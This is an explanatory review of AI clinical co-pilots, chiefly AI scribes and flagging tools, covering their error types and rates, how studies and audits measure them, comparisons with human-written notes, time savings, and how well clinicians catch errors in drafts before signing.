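# Clinical co-pilots that draft notes and flag overlooked findings: error rates, automation bias, deskilling and oversight

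## What clinical co-pilots do and how their errors are measured

A clinical co-pilot is an AI tool that drafts text or raises warnings for a clinician, who still makes the decisions. Some co-pilots write the first version of a visit note, a letter or a reply to a patient. Others read a record or a medical image and point to something the clinician may have missed, such as an unsuitable drug, a polyp in the bowel or a tumour. Many newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to an input. The tools that mark images usually use pattern-recognition software built to detect particular kinds of abnormality.

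AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it. They have spread at a pace rare for digital technology in health care, according to *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026). *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Elion Health listed more than 88 such products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier. By May 2026 hospitals across the United States were installing them, HealthDay (2026) reported. Their appeal is less paperwork, but there is a worry that busy clinicians will sign drafts without noticing the errors in them.

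### One consultation, three tools

Suppose a 61-year-old man who smokes sees his general practitioner about a cough that has lasted six weeks. The practice uses an AI scribe, and the doctor tells him so at the start. A microphone picks up the conversation, software transcribes it, and an LLM condenses the transcript into a note under template headings. Some products also draw on the patient's existing record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists further outputs, including referral letters, clinical codes and suggested follow-up tasks.

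The scribe produces a draft, which the doctor has to read, correct and save. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and calls for a check every time the scribe runs. Once the doctor has signed the note, the practice may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. If it does delete them, the only remaining evidence of what the draft left out is the doctor's and patient's memory of the consultation.

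Next the doctor enters a diagnosis of chest infection and orders an antibiotic. A checking tool receives the complaint, the history, any test results, the diagnosis and the drugs from the record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied one such tool, AI Consult, in Nairobi clinics. It uses an LLM to return a colour for severity, a reason and a suggested action. In this case, the screen might show a red warning that nothing in the record points to a bacterial infection. The doctor can drop the antibiotic, or keep it and carry on.

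The doctor also sends the patient for a chest scan. An image tool marks a small shadow on the left lung. A radiologist uses this output, and it matters when they see it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes concurrent reading, where the marks are available throughout, from second reading, where the radiologist interprets the scan alone before seeing the marks. The general practitioner then works from the radiologist's report.

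The three tools are connected. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe scribes as a gateway technology, because the note determines what information other software will have later. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy but the draft omits it and the doctor doesn't notice, the checking tool has no allergy to compare with the prescription. It will show no warning, even though it is working as designed.

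### Errors in a draft

Drafting and flagging produce different kinds of errors. Errors in drafts are fabrications, omissions or distortions. A fabrication, which researchers often call a hallucination, is content that nothing in the consultation or the record supports. An omission is clinically relevant content from the consultation or record that the draft leaves out. A distortion misstates something that was said or recorded. Draper and colleagues give examples: a note with "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed chest pain, a note that left out the patient's night-time urination, and a note that gave the duration of symptoms as a week instead of a year.

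Some real errors fit more than one category. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes that three commercial scribes produced in June and August 2026 from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for menstrual cramps. This could equally be counted as a distorted medication list or as one invented drug and one missing drug. Another note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. The consultation was about chest pain, and such an entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

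Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, add a class of error for text that is correct but irrelevant or in the wrong place. They also point out that omissions may be the hardest errors to find, because the reader has to recall the conversation, perhaps several patients later, rather than recognise a wrong statement on the page.

Errors differ in severity, so counting them is not enough. Draper and colleagues played eight acted consultations to seven scribes between August 2024 and January 2025 and had four doctors rate each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, but only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of fabrications. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the severe errors because there were so many of them. The team then combined the ratings into an impact score. One version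 adds up e^w − e for each error, where w is the error's average severity, so one fatal error counts about as much as 31 negligible ones. This weighting is a judgement, and a different one could change which scribe looks safest.

Error rates also depend on the unit counted. If 1.5% of the sentences in a scribe's notes contain a fabrication, and errors fall independently, more than a third of 30-sentence notes contain at least one. Both rates correctly describe the same notes, so a vendor can quote the lower one and a critic the higher. This is one reason to distrust direct comparisons between published rates. Hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Differences between models and tasks also account for some of that range.

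A scribe's measured error rate also depends on how strict the reviewer is, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used. Fox and colleagues used two LLMs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, to review candidate errors against the full transcript, and a third model to settle disagreements. They instructed the reviewers to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, one model confirmed 9.3% under this instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with the evidence and all other settings unchanged. The share of sampled notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

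### Missed problems and false alarms

A flag is a warning or mark that draws attention to a possible error or finding. A flagging tool can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and two numbers measure how often each happens. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged.

Take 1,000 scans, of which 10 show cancer, and a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

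| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 9 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy scans. An advertisement could fairly call it 90% accurate, since it classifies 900 of the 1,000 scans correctly. But a radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, which here is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

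The cause is the rarity of the disease. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula, in which prevalence means the share of cases that have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed cancer instead of 10, the same tool would produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 50%. So a positive predictive value measured on scans with many cancers does not apply to a screening clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy.

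Manufacturers cannot raise a tool's sensitivity without side effects. Most tools compute a score and flag cases above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces missed findings but increases false alarms. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men who had biopsies. At a cut-off of 0.08, the measure had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6% but cut specificity to 3%, while a cut-off of 0.15 gave a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%. In a co-pilot, a low threshold can also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians start to ignore warnings after too many unhelpful ones and so lose the benefit of the extra sensitivity.

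All these figures describe the tool alone. A radiologist may dismiss a correct mark or find a cancer that the tool missed, so the FDA recommends comparing radiologists who have the tool's marks with those who do not. The comparison also needs a trusted answer for every case. A biopsy can often settle whether a shadow was cancer, but no such test exists for a treatment plan, so studies of tools that check these plans have to rely on other doctors' judgement of what counts as a mistake.

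### Four degrees of supervision

How much harm an error does depends on who checks the output and when. With review before every use, a clinician checks each output before it takes effect, as the English rules for scribes require. With review of exceptions only, a clinician checks the outputs that meet some criterion, such as a suspicious finding or a low confidence score, and the rest take effect unchecked. With later sampling, all outputs take effect at once and someone checks a portion of them afterwards. With no supervision, nobody checks an output unless a patient or colleague notices that something went wrong. Use is autonomous whenever an output takes effect without a clinician checking that case first, which includes the cases not flagged under review of exceptions and all cases under later sampling.

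An organisation can combine these arrangements. NHS England wants users to approve every scribe output and wants continuing audits of the notes. Approval can stop an error in one patient's record, while an audit can show that a product keeps making the same error.

Small audits can miss rare errors. Korom and colleagues describe an audit of 100 randomly selected cases soon after an earlier version of their tool went live in February 2024, while clinicians were still reviewing its advice themselves. The auditors found no unsafe response among the 99 cases they could assess. This suggests that unsafe responses were not common, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30 patients a day in a service with a thousand daily visits. To find rare errors, auditors need a much larger sample or a way to pick out the risky cases.

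The value of having a clinician review every output before use depends on the catch rate, the share of a tool's errors that the clinician notices and corrects. If 30 drafts in 100 contain an error and the clinician corrects two-thirds of them, 10 faulty notes still enter the record. With flagging tools, review can also miss findings the tool overlooked, because only a flag prompts a second look. Searching less carefully where nothing is flagged is one form of automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants.

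### What a study can show

When researchers say that a co-pilot works, they may be referring to the quality of its output, the quality of clinicians' decisions, or patients' health. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next. A doctor may ignore a correct warning, and a patient who receives a better prescription might have recovered anyway. Most research so far has focused on the quality of output. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro wrote in February 2026 that AI scribes appeared to save time and produce reasonable notes, but that their safety for patients remained an open question.

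In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, clinicians or clinics get the tool. With enough of them, the groups should be alike in everything else, so any difference in results can be credited to the tool. But recruiting for a trial, running it and publishing the results can take so long that the model tested may be a generation or two old by then.

A before-and-after study compares results before and after a tool is introduced. It costs little and uses real patients, but it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network behind AI Consult, introduced simple rule-based reminders in 2019–2020, before it used LLMs. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time,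 so it is unknown how much of the rise the reminders produced.

A simulated-case experiment gives clinicians or tools cases that the researchers have prepared. Because the researchers know the right answers and can plant errors, they can measure a catch rate directly. They can also run identical consultations through competing products. However, these experiments don't reproduce ordinary working conditions. Biro and colleagues had researchers read the patient's part from edited scripts, and they acknowledge that real speech varies more. In imaging, the FDA accepts sets of old scans with extra cancer cases added as a substitute for a field trial, but warns that the added cases are likely to change how readers perform. Someone who finds cancer in every third scan looks harder than someone who finds it in every hundredth. A session of test cases also cannot show slow effects such as deskilling,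 in which clinicians lose a skill after a tool takes over the task.

A study observes only a sample, so its result is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Fox and colleagues found a confirmed error in 31.3% of 565 notes, with an interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. Small samples give wider intervals. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 of the confirmed errors that the team showed them, but the interval for that 100% starts at 75.8%. These intervals account only for chance in sampling, not for how strict the reviewers were, which changed the error rate in this study far more than chance could.

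Many trials report an odds ratio. The odds of an error are the number of cases with an error divided by the number without, and the odds ratio is the odds in the group with the tool divided by the odds in the group without it. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means fewer errors with the tool. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Odds ratios are easy to misread when errors are common. Cutting errors from 20% of visits to 10% halves them, while cutting them from 60% to 40% removes a third, yet both give an odds ratio of 0.44.

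## How AI scribes write notes and how often the notes are wrong

An AI scribe turns a consultation into a note in several steps. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, points out that each step works only from the output of the one before. If the microphone misses a word, later steps can only infer it from the context.

### From the microphone to the record

A microphone picks up only what people say. If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen, finds it tender and says nothing, the scribe cannot record the tenderness. In the before-and-after study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, doctors often had to add the physical examination by hand because they had not described it aloud in enough detail. Even with these additions, the scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' own notes but recorded fewer symptoms. Adding video may help. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation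 by Menz and colleagues in which it removed almost all the omissions that audio-only scribes made in medication histories.

Speech recognition then estimates which words most probably produced each stretch of sound. Noise, overlapping voices, unfamiliar accents and specialist terms make it less reliable, and Kuhn cites research in which software transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients during home visits. Errors in short words can be serious. If the software misses the "don't" in "I don't take aspirin", the transcript contains a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a similar case, in which a scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", which means no loss of the insulation around the nerves. It is unclear which step caused that error.

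Many transcription errors never reach the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes between December 2024 and February 2025 on recordings of 14 simulated visits. The four that produced full transcripts made an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only 19.5% of these errors appeared in it. The LLM probably corrects some of the others from context. Drug names are harder to correct, because a wrong name can look as plausible as the right one. In a simulated hernia case, one note left out Stalevo, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and replaced entacapone, another Parkinson's drug, with an anticonvulsant.

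The software also has to work out who is speaking. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from the same voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or relative. A wrong label can turn a doctor's question into a patient's complaint, even if every word is transcribed correctly. The LLM can also attach a fact to the wrong person when the labels are correct. For example, in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

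The LLM receives the transcript and formatting instructions, and writes the note by adding one likely piece of text after another. The result tends to read like an ordinary clinical note even when the consultation was unusual. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the rash.

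Scribes can also record care that was only discussed as if it had been given. One doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as care the patient had received. Another note said that a heart tracing had taken place that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. A third listed two prescriptions after the doctor had offered a choice between two antibiotics. A reader who checks only whether a topic came up in the consultation would miss these errors, because the doctors had mentioned all these things.

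The template determines the note's headings and can also determine what the note leaves out. One of the three scribes omitted the doctor's working diagnosis in 22 consultations, across both templates the team tried, while the team found no such omissions with the other two. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice for gastroenteritis without the diagnosis.

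Last, the draft goes into the patient's record. A scribe that can read the record has the patient's name, sex and date of visit before anyone speaks. The scribes in this audit had no access to a record, and they often made these details up. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

### An audit of three scribes in 2026

Fox and colleagues' audit is the most recent detailed count of such errors. It used 57 recorded British general-practice consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 consultations that the team wrote, most of which included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the three scribes were given replayed audio. The third was given transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, one in each of two templates.

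Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error on each of eleven passes and for anything else on the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. The panel of LLMs then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. That is an average of 1.09 per note, though most notes had none and the worst had 18. Different passes sometimes found the same mistake, so the team's main estimate of distinct errors is lower, at about 265. A cruder way of grouping the findings gives between 352 and 529.

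Misstatements made up 33.5% of the 618 findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced or irrelevant text 7.4%. The rest did not fit these categories. The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one case, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and the note gave half that dose. In another, the note replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. Invented names and sexes accounted for 93 findings, missing diagnoses for 53, invented dates for 44 and examinations that never took place for 42.

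Invented identities and dates should be rarer where the scribe has access to the patient's record. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with a confirmed error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rates also differed between products. The scribe that received transcripts had errors in 21.3% of notes, while the two that worked from audio had errors in 40.4% and 42.3%. This comparison isn't fair, because a scribe given a finished transcript can't make speech recognition errors.

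The share of omissions is probably low because of the method. In earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Here the panel confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can disprove a false statement by reading the transcript, but to call something an omission, they have to judge that the note should have contained it. The panel also dismissed a suspected omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, even under a heading where a doctor would not look for it.

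Clinicians would probably have counted more errors than the panel did. Fox, the lead author and a physician, upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors in his sample. He and the independent clinician also judged as real errors all 13 candidates they saw that the panel had rated important but rejected. But together they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown. The number of errors found also depended on the LLM. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found an error in 54.8% of a sample of notes and Claude Opus 5 alone in 27.8%.

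The study comes from Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if hospitals conclude that scribes need checking. McKay's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* names Sebastian Fox as the company's chief executive. But the team used a strict standard, kept Composo's products out of the measurement, and published every finding. It also published its prompts and code, so outsiders can repeat the method on other products. They can't verify the figures for these three scribes, because the team didn't name them or publish their notes.

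### Older scribes, missing facts and serious errors

Fox and colleagues counted errors that the reviewers could confirm. Anderson and colleagues instead compared the notes with a list of key facts that a good note for each simulated visit should contain. On average, the five scribes got 26.3% of these facts wrong or left them out, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Error rates ranged from 16.7% for the best scribe to 46.1% for the worst, a free product.

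The scribes mostly failed on different facts. All five correctly reported the same 35.8% of the key facts and failed on the same 4.3%. A doctor who has learned one product's weak points may therefore check the wrong parts of a note after a change of supplier.

Two clinicians also rated how much harm each error could do. An average of three errors per visit could have caused moderate or severe harm, and the range was 0 to 21. Thirteen errors could have caused severe harm or death. In the worst case, a simulated patient had pneumonia and sepsis, and the doctor planned immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. In the free scribe's note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. No real patients were involved, so the ratings are judgements about what might happen if a later clinician relied on the note. The scribes tested were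 versions available in early 2025 or before, so error rates for current products may differ.

The Davis pilot that Taylor describes involved real patients. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used one scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of those drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and misattributed or accidentally included information in 9.3%. Altogether, 32% had a problem that the physician considered more than negligible, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One such draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan. Another omitted a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

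These rates could be too low or too high. The physicians rated the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, with no recording to check against, so they may have forgotten some of what the drafts left out. They were also volunteers who adopted the tool early, and most rated fewer notes than the project requested. But the survey counted anything the physician would have included as an omission, so the error rate partly reflects doctors' personal styles.

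### Why published rates run from about 1% to over 30%

The lowest widely cited rate comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in LLM-written notes and found that 1.47% of the sentences contained fabrications. Near the high end, Palm and colleagues, who work with a scribe vendor, reported fabrications in 31% of the vendor's notes. Fox and colleagues review both studies, and the table lists them with the others.

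| Study | Scribes tested | Who judged | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | LLM-written notes, published 2025 | 50 doctors | Sentences with a fabrication | 1.47% |
| Taylor | One scribe, July–August 2024 | The physician who saw the patient | Notes with a potentially serious error | 5.3% |
| Taylor | One scribe, July–August 2024 | The physician who saw the patient | Notes with a fabrication | 11.5% |
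| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, December 2024–February 2025 | Researchers with a list of key facts | Key facts wrong or missing | 26.3% |
| Palm and colleagues | One vendor's scribe, published 2025 | Raters answering one yes-or-no question | Notes with a fabrication | 31% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | LLMs told to refute each candidate | Notes with any confirmed error | 31.3% |

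Reported error rates differ partly because studies count different units, and a low rate per sentence can mean a high rate per note. The rates also depend on how serious an error must be to count. In the Davis pilot, the same physicians found a problem in 32% of drafts and a potentially serious one in 5.3% of the same drafts, a sixfold difference due entirely to which problems were counted.

The measured error rate also depends on who looks for errors and how. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study, by Bergman and colleagues, of 385 consultations. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have raised some false alarms. But if it was mostly right, surveys of users miss most errors, and the low rates they report partly reflect how well users look.

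Reviewers also disagree about what a scribe may infer. Suppose a patient takes metformin and discusses blood sugar, and the note says "type 2 diabetes" although nobody used those words. Some reviewers would call this a fabrication and others a reasonable inference. In a study by another vendor's research team, accepting reasonable inferences cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

Studies that count the same thing can have much closer results. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes and the Davis physicians found one in 18%, although the scribes, reviewers and methods all differed. One match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from differing definitions, and that a hospital should ask for a vendor's error definition and review instructions along with its error rate.

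### Comparisons with notes written by people

Clinicians also forget things and write down things that are wrong, so an AI scribe's error rate alone is weak evidence of whether scribes make records worse. In the largest comparison of different products, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the audio, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which came from AI scribes (HealthDay, 2026).

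The raters used a modified version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on the quality of clinical notes. The modified version gives up to five points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, for a maximum of 50. The human notes scored higher in all five cases and on all ten qualities. The scribes did worst on thoroughness, where they were 1.23 points behind. The largest gap by far was in a case of acute back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes scored 20.3. epocrates reports that this recording had background noise. The people heard the same noise, so the result suggests that they are much better than the scribes at following speech in poor conditions.

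According to Federal Practitioner, the human writers in the study had more time than they would have had in a real clinic, and contracts prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual vendors. Because the vendors are not named, readers cannot tell which generation of models the scores describe. The questionnaire is also imprecise. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of just 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note, so disagreement between raters could hardly produce a gap of 23 points, but it does make small differences hard to interpret.

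Notes can also score well despite missing facts. The five scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested averaged 36 out of 45 on the original PDQI-9, although more than a quarter of the key facts in their notes were wrong or missing. Readers may rate a fluent, well-organised note highly without noticing what it lacks. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products omitted information, but each still received a rating of good or excellent for its notes.

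Some comparisons favour scribes or show no clear difference. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' own notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on thoroughness. The results likely differ because the clinicians in the 18-pair study wrote their notes during a working day, when people keep notes short. With so few pairs, chance could also have contributed.

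Morey and colleagues compared the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes, who take notes in the room, in 710 emergency department visits, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. Physicians wrote more of the text themselves and spent more time on notes when they used the AI.

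Only Palm and colleagues directly compared the rate of one kind of error, finding fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. The physicians' rate may be too high, because doctors write down things they saw or already knew, and a rater could easily mistake these for fabrications. If so, the difference of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate, although it comes from a vendor's study and depends on a single question.

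All these studies scored drafts before a clinician had corrected them. They don't show how good the final notes were.

### Time saved and burnout

Scribes have so far saved a modest amount of time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 physicians in 14 specialties, which ran from November 2024 to early January 2025. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a second could use a scribe called Nabla and a third worked as usual. Compared with the third group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase). For a doctor who spends five minutes on each note, a 9.5% reduction would save about half a minute per note.

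The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the time saved per scribed visit may have been larger. Both groups also reported less strain. On a scale from 0 to 400, task-load scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla compared with usual care, and exhaustion scores improved slightly. The evidence of reduced strain was stronger for DAX, although DAX had no measurable effect on time. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring than writing a note, even when it takes as long. But the physicians knew which group they were in, and volunteers who hope a tool will help may rate their work more favourably once they get it.

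The trial produced little safety data. Users of both scribes reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" on a five-point scale, and there was one mild adverse event. Nobody audited the notes, and the two-month trial was too small and too short to detect a rare harm.

Larger and longer studies found broadly similar results. Kuhn summarises a study across several health systems in which documentation time fell modestly and the number of visits rose slightly, but the time clinicians spent on records after hours did not fall. Primary care clinicians gained more than specialists. A before-and-after study at several hospitals, published in September 2026, also concluded that a scribe reduced the documentation burden, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026). Its design cannot rule out that another change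 at the same time explains the result.

Time savings also depend on how much of the draft a clinician rewrites. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor who changes most of the words is close to writing the note again, while one who changes very few saves a lot of time, either because the drafts are good or because the doctor gives them little attention.

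Users tend to like scribes even when they notice errors. An August 2025 survey described in *Ambient AI in Primary Care* included 141 British general practitioners who were using one. Of them, 80% said that it reduced documentation time and 55% rated its notes better than their standard ones, but 32% said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Users in a pilot at Permanente, an American medical group, may likewise have given favourable ratings despite noticing errors. Permanente Medicine reports that 78% of the ratings were four or five stars, but users rated only 14% of the 63,000 visits.

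### What patients notice

Patients can spot errors that clinicians have missed, because they know their own history and increasingly read their records. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records, and that patients were often the ones who noticed. The Next Web, which reported the warning, says 27 scribes are in use across the health service in England. Besides the missing "null", the examples included a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. These errors were in records and letters that had already left the consulting room, unlike the errors in most audits.

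Such reports show that errors get through, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many scribed consultations they are drawn from or how many patients looked at their notes. Many patients have probably had a scribed consultation without realising it. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, which the watchdog commissioned after patients had complained about errors. Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* reports that 89% of those polled were not aware of a scribe in any NHS appointment during the past year. Some of them will have had no appointment, or one without a scribe, but the Usher Institute says that about 40% of British general practitioners have used the tools.

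Records also contained many errors unrelated to AI. An earlier survey for Healthwatch England found that one in four adults had spotted a mistake in their NHS record (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). The mistakes ranged from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses and medications. A study of whether scribes have increased or reduced errors would have to compare signed notes from similar consultations with and without a scribe, using the same definition of error for both.

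## Whether clinicians catch errors in the drafts they sign

The error rates in the previous section are for drafts before clinicians reviewed them, whereas patients are affected by the reviewed note, letter or reply. Hospitals and vendors usually present this review as the safeguard, but clinicians miss some errors. Whether drafting makes records better or worse depends on how often they miss them.

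### How good the review has to be

Suppose a share p of drafts contains a serious error, and reviewers find and correct a share c of those drafts. A share p(1 − c) then enters the record with the error still in it. Clinicians who write without a co-pilot also make serious errors, in a share h of their documents. Drafting reduces the number of faulty documents only if p(1 − c) is less than h, which rearranges to:

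c > 1 − h/p

If 20% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians make one in 5% of the documents they write themselves, clinicians have to catch more than 75% of the faulty drafts (1 − 5/20) for drafting to reduce serious errors. At exactly 75%, 5 faulty drafts in 100 get through, the same rate as when clinicians write the documents themselves. The table gives the break-even catch rate for other assumed values.

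| Drafts with a serious error (p) | Clinicians' own rate 1% | Clinicians' own rate 5% | Clinicians' own rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0% | no review needed |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 97% | 83% | 67% |

How many errors clinicians need to catch depends as much on their own error rate, which is often unknown, as on the tool's. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the scribe's drafts had a potentially serious error. If the same doctors make such errors in 5% of the notes they write themselves, they need to correct only about 6% of the faulty drafts to match that rate, but if they make them in 1%, they need to correct 81%. Palm and colleagues measured both rates and found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. On those figures, reviewers would need to catch a little over a third of the AI's fabrications to match the physicians' rate.

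The formula treats the catch rate, c, as fixed, but c may fall as drafts improve, because reviewers who rarely find an error may check less carefully. If p, the share of drafts with errors, fell from 20% to 5% while c fell from 80% to 20%, the share of documents still faulty after review would stay at 4%. The formula also leaves out any errors that reviewers add.

A direct way to measure c is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Another is to compare drafts and final versions with a trusted account of what happened. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, cites an encouraging study of dictation software, which turns a doctor's speech into text without summarising it. Human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. But dictation errors tend to be odd words in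 the doctor's own sentences, which are easier to spot than a plausible but wrong sentence from an LLM. Dictation services also often employ a typist to correct the text before the doctor sees it.

The vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues implies a much lower figure. If every error that its automated reviewer flagged was real, clinicians working without help noticed only about a quarter of the faulty notes. If some flags were false alarms, the share would be higher. The 75% needed in the worked example lies between the two estimates, so they don't show whether review is good enough.

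### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. To check a draft, the reviewer has to compare it with days or weeks of notes, many of them written by other people.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested this under time pressure at NYU Langone Health in New York, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They collected two accounts of each of 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023. The patient's own doctors had written one, and a tool in the hospital's record system had drafted the other with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) spent ten minutes on each patient's record. They then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing whether a person or the tool had written it.

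The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior doctors, who also didn't know the source, then made 200 comparisons between the edited versions. They found the AI versions more complete, but judged that the physicians' version had fewer false statements in 26% of comparisons and the AI version had fewer in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small warns that AI text can convince clinicians that it is correct.

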